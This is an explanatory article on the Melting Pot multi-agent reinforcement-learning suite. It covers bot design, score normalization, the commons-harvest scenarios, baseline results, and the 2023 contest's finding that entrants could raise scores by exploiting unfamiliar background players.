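Suppose training on Clean Up produces two agents that always clean and five that always eat. All seven play in every training episode, so there are always two cleaners. One test scenario has six focal places and a bot that cleans only while at least two others are cleaning. Each draw has a two-in-seven chance of picking a cleaner, so the chance of getting fewer than two cleaners in six draws is

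(5/7)⁶ + 6 × (2/7) × (5/7)⁵ ≈ 0.45.

In almost half the episodes, the group would have at most one cleaner and no help from the bot. Agents that could do both jobs and choose between them by watching the others would avoid this problem.

Leibo and colleagues intended this penalty. They compare the focal population to a manufacturer's self-driving cars, which may be a small minority on the road one day and a majority the next, so no car can count on a particular partner. The penalty makes less sense for a team that will always work together, such as a fixed set of warehouse robots, for which specialization might be best.

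### How to make a bot

A designer first decides how the bot should behave, such as "never fires the beam" or "cleans only when others do". The designer can then attach rewards to game events, such as a player eating an apple or zapping another player. These pseudo-rewards are used only to train the bot. They make its task easier than that of the focal agents, which must learn from images and the game's own rewards.

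In a team game called Capture the Flag, a bot that moves at random rarely captures the flag, so it has little chance to learn from doing so. For the 2021 version, the designers rewarded the steps that lead to a capture:

| Event | Pseudo-reward |
|---|---|
| Zapping an opponent | 1 |
| Zapping the opponent who carries the flag | 2 |
| Returning a dropped flag to base | 3 |
| Picking up the other team's flag | 5 |
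| Capturing the flag | 25 |
| Losing the flag to the other team | −25 |

Designers can also shape a bot through the partners it trains with. The aggressive bots in Territory learned to fight by training alongside bots that were rewarded for fighting. They had no such reward themselves and still pursued the game's real rewards.

For behavior too complicated for a single set of rewards, the designers built "puppets", networks that take a goal as an extra input. During training the goal changes at random intervals, and the puppet earns reward for following the current one. In the finished bot, a short script chooses the goal using rules of the form "if this event happens, switch to that behavior".

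Inside the network, several simpler policies share control. The probability of action *a*, given what the puppet has seen, *x*, is

*π*(*a* | *x*) = Σ_z *α*_z *π*_z(*a* | *x*)

where the weights *α*_z depend on the goal and add up to 1. Suppose one of two policies fires the cleaning beam with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. If the goal "clean" gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the puppet fires with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The designers don't set the weights by hand, since the network learns them in training.

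Scripts let a puppet react to its partner. In Coins, each of two players has a color, and both collect coins of either color. Any coin is worth 1 to the player who takes it, but if it is the other player's color, the other player loses 2. One bot takes only its own color until its partner has taken three coins of the bot's color within 150 steps. It then takes every coin it can for the next 150 steps. A harsher bot responds the same way after a single such coin, for 100 steps. A focal agent does best by cooperating with either of these bots. In another scenario, the bot never retaliates, so the agent does best by taking every coin.

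Like the agents they test, bots must play with unfamiliar partners, so the designers trained them with some partners likely to resemble future focal agents. In a rock-paper-scissors game, for example, bots that specialized in one choice trained alongside others that pursued the game's normal rewards.

The designers tested each candidate bot in 10 to 30 episodes with other bots, usually including both familiar and unfamiliar ones. They rejected candidates that failed to do what their rewards were meant to teach. This test can catch a bot that has learned the wrong behavior but may miss one that fails only occasionally. A bot that misbehaves in one episode out of 20 has a 60 percent chance of behaving correctly in all of 10 episodes, and a 21 percent chance of doing so in all of 30.

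Some faults also came from the surrounding software. According to *Releases*, Google DeepMind's version history for the suite, puppets in a scenario shared their internal state until an update in August 2022, so one puppet's experience could have affected what another did.

### Putting scores on a common scale

A return of 30 may be excellent in one game and poor in another. To compare results across games, Leibo and colleagues convert each return to a scale from 0 to 1:

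score = (agent's return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

The lowest return usually comes from an agent that acts at random, and the highest from an exploiter, an agent trained directly on the test scenario to maximize its own return. If the random agent gets 2, the exploiter 12 and the agent under test 9, the score is (9 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 0.7.

The exploiter's return is only a rough upper bound. Strong bots can beat an exploiter so consistently that it never learns how to win, whereas agents that train against each other face opponents that improve at about the same pace. In games such as Clean Up and commons harvest, exploiters can also score lower because they are selfish, when several focal agents need to cooperate. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters with shared rewards might give a better upper bound.

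If another agent does better than the exploiter, that agent's return becomes the top of the scale. Adding a method with a return of 22 to the example above lowers the score of the agent with 9 from 0.7 to 0.35, even though that agent's return hasn't changed. Some researchers keep the exploiter's return at 1 instead, so scores can exceed 1, as with the Advantage Alignment agents' average of 1.63. Scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same end points.

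The scale is least informative when the exploiter does no better than random play. Suppose both get 2, and the best of the tested agents gets 4. That agent scores 1, even if a skilled player could get 12. If 12 were the top of the scale, the agent would score only 0.2. Agapiou and colleagues list 16 scenarios where the exploiter failed in this way, including one on the Closed map of commons harvest. Five of the 16 came from a rock-paper-scissors game, and a different type of exploiter did well in those.

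A very bad random agent can also inflate scores. In Coins, a player gains 1 for each coin it collects and loses 2 each time the other player takes a coin of its color. Half the coins a player takes are the other player's color, so if both take every coin they can and collect equal numbers, each earns about zero on average. The random agent's return was far below zero, perhaps because it picked up few coins while its partner kept taking coins of the random agent's color.

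Suppose the random agent gets −90, the best agent 10 and a third agent 0. The third agent's normalized score is (0 + 90)/(10 + 90) = 0.9, which looks nearly perfect. In the actual results, all the tested methods seemed to do well in Coins, but when Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play, they found that none had learned to cooperate.

In some cooking scenarios, the random agent did better than every other agent because the trained agents interfered with their partner, a competent bot that mainly needed others to stay out of its way. Interpreting a normalized score therefore requires the raw returns and preferably a recording of the play.

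### Measuring the effect on the bots

Leibo and colleagues' first measure of how focal agents affect the bots is the background per-capita return, which is the bots' average return. In the seven-player example, this is (10 + 10 + 5 + 5 + 0)/5 = 6. A different focal population that also averaged 30 but left the bots with 15 each would get the same main score, even though the bots did much better.

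The other measure is the equality of the bots' returns. It uses the equality formula given earlier but counts negative returns as zero, so fines can't make the result meaningless. For the five bots in the example, the differences add up to 100, so equality is 1 − 100/(2 × 5 × 30), or about 0.67.

Leibo and colleagues applied both measures to their 2021 results. They left out purely competitive games, and they left out resident scenarios because those had too few bots. On average, bots earned more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. The main exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, where the prosocial agents had not learned their part of the work.

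The prosocial agents usually did not make the bots' returns less equal. In a game based on chicken, they greatly raised the bots' average return but made the returns slightly less equal, probably because only some bots found a cooperative partner to exploit. These effects don't appear in the main score.

### Roles and the 2022 version

The first version of Melting Pot fully supported only games in which all players had the same kinds of observations and actions. Agapiou and colleagues added roles, which determine what a player can see and do. In Daycare, for example, the parent can pick fruit from trees but can't tell which fruit the child likes. The child knows what it likes but can reach only the fruit on shrubs.

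A scenario now also specifies a list of roles, and a program called a substrate factory builds the game from that list. Researchers can use the factory to train agents for every role, but they don't know in advance which combination of roles a test will use. For each focal role, the program draws from the agents trained for that role. A population can therefore have separate agents for parent and child roles, but it still can't rely on a fixed division of labor among players with the same role.

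*Melting Pot*, the 2021 launch announcement by Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, listed 21 substrates and over 85 scenarios. The 2022 version of the suite had over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios.

Melting Pot 2.0 replaced all the earlier substrates, bots and scenarios, so scores from the first version can't be compared with scores from the second, even for games with the same name. The Open map of commons harvest, for instance, went from sixteen players to seven. The launch announcement named universalization as one of the suite's three aims. However, the 2022 protocol describes only scenarios with bots, and Google DeepMind no longer lists universalization among the aims on the project page.

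### Current version and upkeep

Version 2.3.0, released in June 2024, added the scenarios from the 2023 contest. Of these, one Clean Up scenario used the wrong bot and one Territory scenario was a copy of another. Version 2.4.0, released on December 19, 2024, corrected the Clean Up scenario and deleted the Territory copy. Anyone comparing new results with contest scores therefore needs to check which version produced them.

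Version 2.4.0 was still the latest release in April 2026. Google DeepMind says it plans to maintain and extend the suite, but it also says Melting Pot is not an officially supported Google product.

Recent activity suggests limited upkeep rather than expansion. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, counted 44 proposed code changes in the year to August 2025, 43 of them from automated accounts. Users reported seven problems or requests in the same period, three of which were closed.

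Two of Melting Pot's lead developers, Alexander Vezhnevets and Joel Leibo, have also worked on Concordia, a newer platform for multi-agent simulations and AI evaluations. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google DeepMind Releases Concordia Library v2.0* names them as Concordia's primary architects.

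## The commons-harvest scenarios and how standard algorithms scored

Melting Pot 2.0 has eleven test scenarios for commons harvest, all with seven players. On the Open map, agents must leave some apples uneaten even though anyone can reach them. On the Closed map, they must defend a room, and on the Partnership map, they must defend one with a partner. The 2021 and 2022 test results show that a training method can do well on one map and badly on another.

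### What the eleven scenarios ask

| Map | Focal agents | Bots | How the bots behave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 5 | 2 | zap readily and overharvest |
| Open | 5 | 2 | never zap, but overharvest |
| Closed | 2 | 5 | never zap, but overharvest |
| Closed | 5 | 2 | never zap, but overharvest |
| Closed | 2 | 5 | zap, and harvest sustainably if they get a room |
| Closed | 5 | 2 | zap, and harvest sustainably if they get a room |
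| Partnership | 1 | 6 | guard one entrance and harvest sustainably |
| Partnership | 5 | 2 | guard one entrance and harvest sustainably |
| Partnership | 1 | 6 | zap aggressively, but harvest sustainably |
| Partnership | 5 | 2 | zap aggressively, but harvest sustainably |
| Partnership | 2 | 5 | never zap, but overharvest |

On the Open map, the five focal agents must harvest with restraint and also stop two bots from stripping the patches. Agapiou and colleagues suggest zapping a bot whenever it comes too close to a patch. The aggressive bots, trained the same way as those in Territory, are quick to fire and good at dodging. The peaceful bots lost reward every time they fired during training, so they learned never to fire and should be easier to drive off.

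Starting positions matter on the Closed map. With two focal agents, each starts inside a room that it can guard alone. With five, two start inside and three start outside. The three outsiders may also try to get in, and they probably zap, so a guard may have more trouble with them than with peaceful bots. A focal agent driven out of its room by a zapping bot can try to return, but it must get past that bot.

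A guard's success can leave other focal agents with nothing. The score would not reward them for taking turns instead. Agapiou and colleagues, who think turn-taking would require a lot of trust, say they have never seen agents learn it spontaneously. The same applies to the Partnership map.

Leibo and colleagues (2021) wanted the bots in the Partnership scenarios to be trustworthy partners, but had found it hard to train agents to trust each other. They solved this by penalizing bots during training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of each room. The bots came to treat the line as a wall, so each learned to guard the entrance on its own side and look after the apples there, much as on the Closed map.

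A focal agent that joins six of these bots needs only to guard the other entrance and harvest carefully. It has never played with its partner before, so this scenario is the clearest test of cooperation with a stranger. However, the bot learned not to cross a line and didn't learn to assess whether its partner is reliable, so the focal agent doesn't have to show that it is.

Cooperation with strangers matters less in the other Partnership scenarios. When five focal agents meet two bots, the two players who start inside are both focal agents, so they can succeed by working with a familiar partner. The same is true when two focal agents meet five peaceful bots, which they must keep out because the bots overharvest.

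### Scores from 2021

The 2021 returns come from the older sixteen-player maps and can't be compared directly with later returns, but they are still useful because Leibo and colleagues published them in raw form.

The researchers tested three learning methods. A3C is a standard actor-critic method, and V-MPO is a newer general-purpose method that limits how far each update can change the policy. OPRE was designed for multiplayer games and chooses among 16 simpler policies in response to what the other players do. The researchers trained a selfish and a prosocial version of each method, giving every agent a billion steps. At 1,000 steps per episode, that is a million episodes, about 250 times as many as agents in the 2017 experiment had completed by the last recording described.

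The table shows the average number of apples per focal agent for V-MPO, along with the exploiters and an agent that moved at random.

| Map and players | Selfish | Prosocial | Exploiter | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, no bots | 16.3 | 65.7 | – | 30.0 |
| Open, 14 focal and 2 zappers | 16.2 | 24.5 | 16.1 | 10.1 |
| Open, 10 focal and 6 zappers | 15.9 | 13.4 | 16.5 | 2.3 |
| Closed, no bots | 99.4 | 26.1 | – | 0.3 |
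| Closed, 14 focal and 2 zappers | 96.8 | 26.0 | 36.1 | 0.2 |
| Closed, 10 focal and 6 zappers | 91.4 | 16.3 | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| Closed, 4 focal and 12 zappers | 81.2 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Partnership, no bots | 21.1 | 45.3 | – | 0.2 |
| Partnership, 12 focal and 4 good partners | 24.6 | 25.6 | 19.0 | 0.2 |
| Partnership, 8 focal and 8 good partners | 28.3 | 12.5 | 24.7 | 0.0 |
| Partnership, 4 focal and 12 good partners | 35.1 | 4.6 | 44.0 | 0.0 |
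| Partnership, 14 focal and 2 zappers | 24.8 | 49.5 | 20.5 | 0.3 |
| Partnership, 10 focal and 6 zappers | 38.7 | 52.1 | 33.7 | 0.1 |
| Partnership, 4 focal and 12 zappers | 102.4 | 52.6 | 224.4 | 0.1 |

Each algorithm had only one training run per map, so small differences, such as 24.6 against 25.6, mean little.

On the Open map, agents moving at random collected nearly twice as many apples as selfish agents playing among themselves. All three selfish methods averaged between 15.9 and 16.7 apples, whether they faced no bots, two or six. The selfish agents probably split the starting apples and got little regrowth. After a billion training steps, they showed no sign of the recovery that Perolat and colleagues saw in 2017, although apples in that game regrew faster in nearly bare patches.

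Selfish V-MPO agents averaged 99.4 apples on the Closed map, about six times as many as on the Open map, and kept most of that return when bots joined. This fits the idea that an agent with its own walled room has a selfish reason to preserve the apples in it. In the later *SocialJax* experiments, however, selfish agents stripped the Closed map as thoroughly as the Open one.

In the Partnership scenario that places four focal agents among twelve aggressive, overharvesting bots, selfish V-MPO agents earned more than in any other Partnership scenario, and the exploiters averaged 224.4. This went against the designers' expectation that the focal agents would usually be unable to find each other and form a partnership, and would have to grab what they could. The bots may have spent so much time zapping one another that they left more apples for the focal agents.

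### Why sharing rewards helped on some maps and hurt on others

A prosocial agent tries to maximize the group's total, so eating a patch's last apple is a loss for it if the group then loses more than one future apple. This gives it a reason to hold back on the Open map, where a selfish agent has little reason to. On the Closed map, a guard already has a reason to conserve apples, so sharing the reward adds little incentive. Sharing still brings the credit-assignment and lazy-agent problems described earlier, which probably explains why the prosocial V-MPO group collected about a quarter as many apples on the Closed map as the selfish group.

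Prosocial agents also face a difficulty specific to tests, where apples eaten by bots add nothing to the focal agents' score. In training, apples eaten by other players count toward a prosocial agent's reward. On the Partnership map, prosocial V-MPO agents scored higher than selfish ones in all three scenarios where focal agents were the majority, and lower in the three where they were not. They did worst among twelve good partners, averaging 4.6 apples compared with 35.1 for selfish agents.

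Bots that harvest unsustainably can also take advantage of the prosocial agents' restraint. On the Open map, two such bots among sixteen players reduced the prosocial V-MPO agents' average by 63 percent, from 65.7 apples to 24.5. With six bots, the prosocial agents averaged fewer apples than the selfish ones.

The same pattern helps explain why prosocial agents did worse across the suite. In a multi-player game based on the prisoner's dilemma, prosocial V-MPO agents earned 18.6 points playing among themselves, and selfish ones earned 7.3. But when a single focal agent joined seven bots that nearly always cooperated, the selfish agent earned 21.3 and the prosocial one 6.0, because exploiting the bots earned the most. Clean Up was an exception. The selfish versions of all three methods earned nothing playing among themselves, while the prosocial versions earned between 36.9 and 188.6.

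Agapiou and colleagues found much the same in 2022 with the new scenarios. Prosocial agents did worse on average but had the best scores on the Open and Partnership maps, and they were the only agents that learned to do significantly better than random play in Clean Up. The researchers concluded that an agent would have to balance self-interest and concern for others according to the situation to do well across the suite.

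### Why exploiters fail on the Open map

On the Open map in 2021, exploiters averaged 16.1 apples with two zappers, the same as selfish A3C agents. The exploiters had trained with the bots used in the test, while the selfish agents had never met them. Both used the same learning method, so unfamiliar partners were not what limited the selfish agents' scores.

The difficulty came from competition among the focal agents. Fourteen exploiters shared the map, and because each learned to maximize its own harvest, each had a reason to take apples before the others did. Training with the two bots did not change that. Prosocial V-MPO agents, which had not trained with the bots, averaged 24.5.

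Exploiters failed differently on the Closed map. With twelve zapping bots, they averaged 0.0 apples, while selfish V-MPO agents averaged 81.2. An untrained exploiter facing bots skilled at guarding the rooms probably never got into one, so never learned what to do there. The only Closed scenario where the 2022 exploiter did no better than random play also had zapping bots, with two playing alongside five focal agents.

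### The 2022 baselines and the changed ranking

For Melting Pot 2.0, Agapiou and colleagues trained three groups of agents per method on each map, again for a billion steps per agent. They used V-MPO, OPRE and an updated A3C, which they renamed ACB, for actor-critic baseline. They also trained prosocial versions of ACB and OPRE. All the agents used a discount factor of 0.99 and a memory network that let them take earlier observations into account. During training, they saved copies of the agents at intervals and tested each copy in every scenario. The learning curves plot test returns alongside training returns, so readers can see whether further training still helps once unfamiliar bots join.

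V-MPO had the highest average score across the suite in 2021, followed by OPRE and A3C. In 2022, ACB, a simpler algorithm than V-MPO, came first, followed by V-MPO and OPRE. Agapiou and colleagues mainly attribute the change to PopArt, a component that rescales an agent's value estimates so that the same settings work in games with very different rewards. Only V-MPO had PopArt in 2021, but ACB and OPRE also had it in 2022.

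This is a hypothesis, and other things changed at the same time. The researchers moved training to different hardware and had to retune the agents, which in 2021 had used published settings without tuning. OPRE kept information about each of the other players separate in 2021 but averaged it in 2022, which may work poorly in large groups. The new scenarios may also have been harder for OPRE. The change in ranking is therefore weak evidence about which learning method is better. The researchers present all their scores as a rough guide to what off-the-shelf methods can do.

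The overall ranking also doesn't hold on every map. Duque and colleagues list normalized scores for the 2022 baselines on the Open map alongside those of their own agents:

| Agents | With two zappers | With two peaceful bots | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | 1.78 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| PPO | 1.15 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Prosocial ACB | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| V-MPO | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
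| ACB | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Exploiter | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| OPRE | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Prosocial OPRE | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| PPO with summed rewards | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here V-MPO beat selfish ACB in both scenarios. Sharing rewards improved ACB's score but greatly reduced OPRE's and PPO's, so the finding that prosocial agents do best on the Open map depends on the learning method. As in 2021, the exploiters, which also used ACB, had the same average score as ordinary ACB agents.

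### How later scores compare

The Advantage Alignment agents have by far the highest scores in this table. With the zappers, they improved on random play 1.9 times as much as prosocial ACB did, and with the peaceful bots, 1.6 times as much.

Part of this lead may come from comparing Duque and colleagues' best run of ten with 2022 baselines averaged over three runs. They also put five copies of the agent from that run in the focal places, whereas the baseline tests drew from all seven agents in a group, including any that had learned poorly. A comparison with the PPO agents, which Duque and colleagues trained themselves, is probably fairer, and the lead there is also large.

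The top of the scale is uncertain too. According to the paper, scores run from random play to an exploiter's return, which would put the exploiter at 1, but its table lists the exploiter at 0.91 and 0.76. This doesn't affect comparisons within a scenario, but a score of 1.63 can't be read as 63 percent better than an exploiter. The tests also covered only the Open map, so they don't show whether these agents could defend a room with a stranger.

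Other recent papers use the game, but their scores are not comparable with the 2022 baselines. The 2026 returns for Phi-Actor-Critic, for instance, come from groups that included no unfamiliar bots. *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (2024) included bots that overharvest and attack, but these bots moved only half as often as the language-model agents. Slower bots take fewer apples and are easier to chase away, so a good harvest there would not show that language models outperform the baselines.

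*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) changes the goal of commons harvest so that an agent succeeds if it eats an apple at some point and no other player ever zaps it. An agent can meet this goal whether it eats a single apple or strips every patch on the map. The selected agent succeeded in 81.7 percent of episodes, just above the required 80 percent, though the 95 percent interval extended down to 77.4. When the researchers retrained one agent at a time against the others' fixed policies, the gains in success probability added up to 0.206, well above their tolerance of 0.05, so at least one agent still had a reason to change its behavior.

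## The 2023 contest and what the scores measure

Researchers produced the scores described so far to compare learning methods. In a contest at NeurIPS 2023, a major machine-learning conference, teams could build their agents however they liked and aimed only for a high score. More than 600 people in over 100 teams took part, and their entries are a good test of whether a high Melting Pot score requires cooperation.

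The organizers, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, MIT and Google DeepMind, wanted to promote "cooperative intelligence", meaning an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also benefit the group, in many environments and with many kinds of partner. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023* told entrants that agents would have to cooperate to get high average returns. The contest report, *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), requires only that an agent in each scenario can achieve its goals while also promoting the total return of all players. But an agent may also be able to achieve its goals in other ways, in which case a high score isn't evidence of cooperation.

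### Four games and 51 hidden tests

Teams entered agents for four games: Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, the Rooms map of Territory, and an eight-player game based on the prisoner's dilemma. In the last game, players collect red or green tokens, which determine whether they cooperate or defect when they confront one another. The contest did not include commons harvest, so the results are only indirect evidence about it.

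| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 hidden ones | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | all 51 hidden ones | 80 | 23 | 8 |

In the development phase, teams had the code for the 22 public scenarios, including the bots, and could use it however they wished, although Melting Pot's usual rules forbid training on test scenarios. During the ten-day practice phase, teams also received scores on 12 of the hidden scenarios and could adjust their agents in response. Each team then chose up to three entries for the final, and its best one counted. Eight of the weaker entries played only 20 episodes per scenario in the final, according to a later reanalysis.

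AIcrowd, the company that hosted the contest, scaled the scores in each scenario so that the worst of the 2022 baselines got 0 and the best got 1. It averaged the scores within each game and then across the four games. Because different baselines did best in different scenarios, a single baseline would usually average less than 1. Eight teams finished above 1, which was a fairly demanding mark.

The ranking was also stable. The teams' 95 percent confidence intervals hardly overlapped, and the order stayed the same when the organizers dropped the best and worst quarters of the episodes, although the scores moved closer together.

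### The hand-written winner

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate set of rules for each game and adjusted them after watching the agents play. It used no machine learning. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the rules in detail. The agents searched for the shortest route to a goal and treated any square that an unfamiliar player could hit with its beam as an obstacle.

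They also had ways of recognizing one another. In Territory, each agent began with a fixed routine of turning and firing paint, and treated any neighbor that didn't do the same as a stranger. When two players met later, each had to fire paint to identify itself. The agents took unclaimed walls and strangers' walls, and after 70 steps they began breaking through walls to reach more. They attacked strangers within reach, and took advantage of the delay before a stranger could fire again.

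In Clean Up, the agents first lined up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the rest ate apples. A cleaner switched to eating if it had seen no dirt for 20 steps or enough other players in the water. It went back to cleaning if it saw no apples for three steps.

The winner's agents all ran the same program and divided the work after the game started, so they avoided Melting Pot's penalty for fixed specialists.

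The rules for the other two games were simpler. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents ate the nearest ripe berry, turned other berries red when none was ripe, and zapped green players that came within range. In the prisoner's dilemma game, they collected red tokens, which stand for defection, and took green ones only when they saw no red. Trivedi and colleagues think hand-written rules did well partly because the games are easy for people to understand, and that learning might have worked better in more complicated games.

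Learning agents also beat the baselines, but their designers built in a lot of knowledge about the games. The Tess-v1 team trained its Territory agents with a reward of 0.75 for capturing a wall and 1 for eliminating another player. MeltingTeam trained its Territory agents in stages, starting with one agent exploring among idle players. It also tried training with the public bots, but this slowed training and brought no significant gain.

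### Why strangers often did badly

Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the background players with low returns. The problem was worse with hand-written policies than with learned ones.

In one Territory recording, two focal agents killed the only background player and then shared the land between them. The scoring rule gave them an incentive to do this. Suppose the background player owned ten walls, and the focal agents killed it at step 200 of a 1,000-step game and immediately repainted them all. Each wall gives a reward of 0.01 per step once the paint has dried, so the pair would gain about 78 points, or 39 each, while the background player would lose 80. The total for all players would hardly change, but the focal agents' score would rise sharply.

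These two agents coordinated an attack and then divided the land peacefully, but they cooperated only with each other. The contest was also meant to test cooperation with strangers.

A milder case comes from a Clean Up scenario with bots that clean once a focal agent starts cleaning. The focal agents lined up to identify one another, got the bots to start cleaning, and then switched to eating for the rest of the game. According to the appendix, this isn't necessarily antisocial. The bots do the cleaning, but they can also eat the apples that grow when the river is clean.

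Some of the teams that trained their agents also saw that the score favored treating strangers differently from their own agents. MeltingTeam believed the ideal strategy in the prisoner's dilemma game was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against everyone else. It instead trained agents that always cooperated, because the two groups were hard to tell apart in the images. A team called rookie wanted its agents in Allelopathic Harvest to turn blue, an unpopular color, so that they could recognize one another. It mixed up the codes for red and blue, found the mistake on the last day, and did poorly in that game.

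Low returns for strangers would be harder to interpret in commons harvest. On the Open map, zapping a bot that strips patches lowers its return but may save apples for everyone else. An agent that drives off a careful harvester could get the same high focal score. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know which bots had low returns and what happened to the apple patches.

### What the organizers learned

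The organizers had assumed that agents trained by reinforcement learning would not exploit the difference between focal and background players. They had not considered hand-written policies, and the teams that used them discovered how to exploit it. The first lesson the organizers drew was that hand-written policies fit the focal score more closely than learned policies do.

The organizers also concluded that they should have ranked teams by their scores in each game instead of by an overall average. The top two teams did very well in a few games and very badly in others. A team that scores 3 in one game and 0.5 in the other three averages 1.125, which beats a team that scores 1.1 in all four. The organizers suspected that the final scenarios were more like the public ones than they had expected, and recommended more varied tests.

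The remaining lesson was to use several measures of welfare, which would have discouraged antisocial play. The organizers planned to apply these lessons in a follow-up contest for language-model agents.

### Estimating what each entry could do

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), including two of the contest's organizers, used the contest data to study which cooperative abilities lay behind the scores. They had results for 26 entries in the 51 hidden scenarios. The organizers had marked each scenario with 16 yes-or-no tags for what it demands, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention.

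Three of the tags (partner choice, time pressure and ostracism) applied to the same scenarios, as did teaching and sanctioning. Removing the duplicates left 13 tags. The researchers then kept only the seven that were associated with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder.

They fitted a Bayesian model to each entry separately. Such a model starts with a range of possible values for each unknown quantity and narrows the range as it takes in data. Here the unknowns were seven abilities, *θ*₁ to *θ*₇, and a "base chance", *ρ*, all between 0 and 1. The expected score in a scenario, also on a scale from 0 to 1, is

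*Λ* = *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ × … × *λ*₇

where *λ*ⱼ is *θ*ⱼ if the scenario demands ability *j*, and *ρ* if it doesn't. Multiplying the factors means that a strength in one ability can't fully make up for a weakness in another.

The table compares the winner's best entry with one from a lower-ranked team, Team 4.

| Estimate | Winner's best entry | Team 4 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Following conventions | 0.57 | 0.70 |
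| Visiting an unfamiliar population | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| Base chance | 0.84 | 0.81 |

The winner's expected score is 0.837⁷, or about 0.29, in a scenario with none of the seven demands, and 0.837⁶ × 0.416, or about 0.14, in one that demands only reciprocity. The Team 4 entry's expected scores are about 0.22 and 0.23, so the winner leads in the first case but not the second.

Among the entries the model could predict reasonably well, those with higher scores had higher base chances, meaning they did better in scenarios that called for none of the tagged abilities. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity, following conventions or dealing with newcomers. Estimates for teaching, forgiveness and time pressure hardly differed between entries. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leading entries, including some that used learning, plausibly gained much of their lead in scenarios that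 did not reward cooperation.

The pattern in the base chances is weaker evidence than it looks. Tešić and colleagues describe *ρ* as the chance of success when no demand is present, but the formula includes it once for every absent demand. Most of the expected score in a scenario tagged with few demands therefore comes from *ρ*, and an entry that is good at everything will have a high *ρ*. The winner's low estimate for reciprocity is stronger evidence, because general skill would have raised it.

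Even that estimate may reflect a particular game, because the model does not account for which substrate a scenario uses. The contest report rated the winner's best entry worst of the eight it examined at the prisoner's dilemma game. If many scenarios tagged for reciprocity come from that game, the estimate could reflect a poor set of rules for that game rather than a general lack of reciprocity.

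Some tags apply to only a few scenarios, so the estimates of the matching abilities have wide ranges. The researchers also dropped six tags because scores were not lower where they applied, though those tags might also describe real abilities. The tags predicted scores poorly for several entries, and for two of the weakest, the model did no better than guessing the entry's average score. The published profiles therefore cover only entries for which the model explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores.

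### How serious are the flaws?

The contest confirmed the main objection to a single score, which is that a team can raise its score by harming players whose returns the score doesn't include. Melting Pot's designers had warned about this and proposed measuring the bots' returns. The contest organizers recorded those returns but did not use them for the ranking.

Adding the bots' returns to the score would not fix it, because an agent that always cooperates could raise those returns by letting the bots exploit it. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no reasonable-sounding measure that works well across the whole suite. Reporting the focal and background returns side by side would at least have exposed the attack in Territory.

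The public and hidden tests were similar partly by design. AIcrowd told entrants that the practice and final scenarios came from the same distribution, and the organizers had built the hidden scenarios to resemble the public ones in the respects they considered important, while varying features such as the number of focal agents or the mix of bots. Teams had also already received scores on 12 of the 51 hidden scenarios.

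Some similarity between practice and test is necessary for practice to be useful, and testing entirely unrelated skills would be unfair. Eight teams beat the best baseline in every phase, so performance did not collapse generally when the tests changed. The agents may have coped well with new partners, or the new partners may have been much like the old ones.

Another objection is that the bots do not learn. Some react within an episode, such as the prisoner's dilemma bots that defect for the rest of the episode once another player has defected on them once or twice, but none carries any memory into the next episode. A team can test its agents against the same bots repeatedly until it finds a weakness, whereas a person or a learning agent would start to resist.

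Leibo and colleagues argue that the suite can improve along with the agents, because better learning methods also produce better bots and anyone can add scenarios. This is only a partial answer, because new bots would remove old loopholes but they too would stop learning once they were part of a test.

*OpenSocialJax*, by Guo and colleagues, instead draws the hidden rules of each game from tens of millions of possibilities and lets all the players adapt over five rounds, so a designer can't tune an agent to one known set of bots. But an agent's score then depends on how its partners change, so two agents may face quite different tests. Fixed bots allow a fairer comparison, and it seems sensible to use both kinds of test.

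### Results without unfamiliar partners

The argument about hidden tests doesn't apply to much of the research that cites Melting Pot, because many papers use its games without the test scenarios that pair agents with unfamiliar partners. In *CoDreamer*, Toledo and Prorok (2024) trained and evaluated agents only on four of the original games, including Daycare and Cooperative Mining, and explained that they were interested in cooperative performance rather than adaptation to strangers. They also removed the conflict of interest between players by replacing their separate rewards with the group's total, and let agents exchange information during play.

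It can be hard to tell what a paper tested. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) reports results on ten "scenarios", but the ones it names, such as Clean Up, are substrates, and its main text mentions no unfamiliar bots. One version of its method scores 100 percent in all three games shown, while a comparison method scores 0 in all three. The scale therefore probably runs from the worst method tested to the best, in which case 100 percent in Clean Up doesn't mean that the group kept the river clean.

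*One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) trained game characters with different personalities on the Open map of commons harvest and two other games. Its main measure there was how often a program could tell from a character's behavior which of ten personalities it had. On the Open map, the program's first guess was right 56 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. This is a reasonable use of the map, but the score doesn't measure whether characters harvest sustainably, since a character could be easy to identify because it always strips patches.

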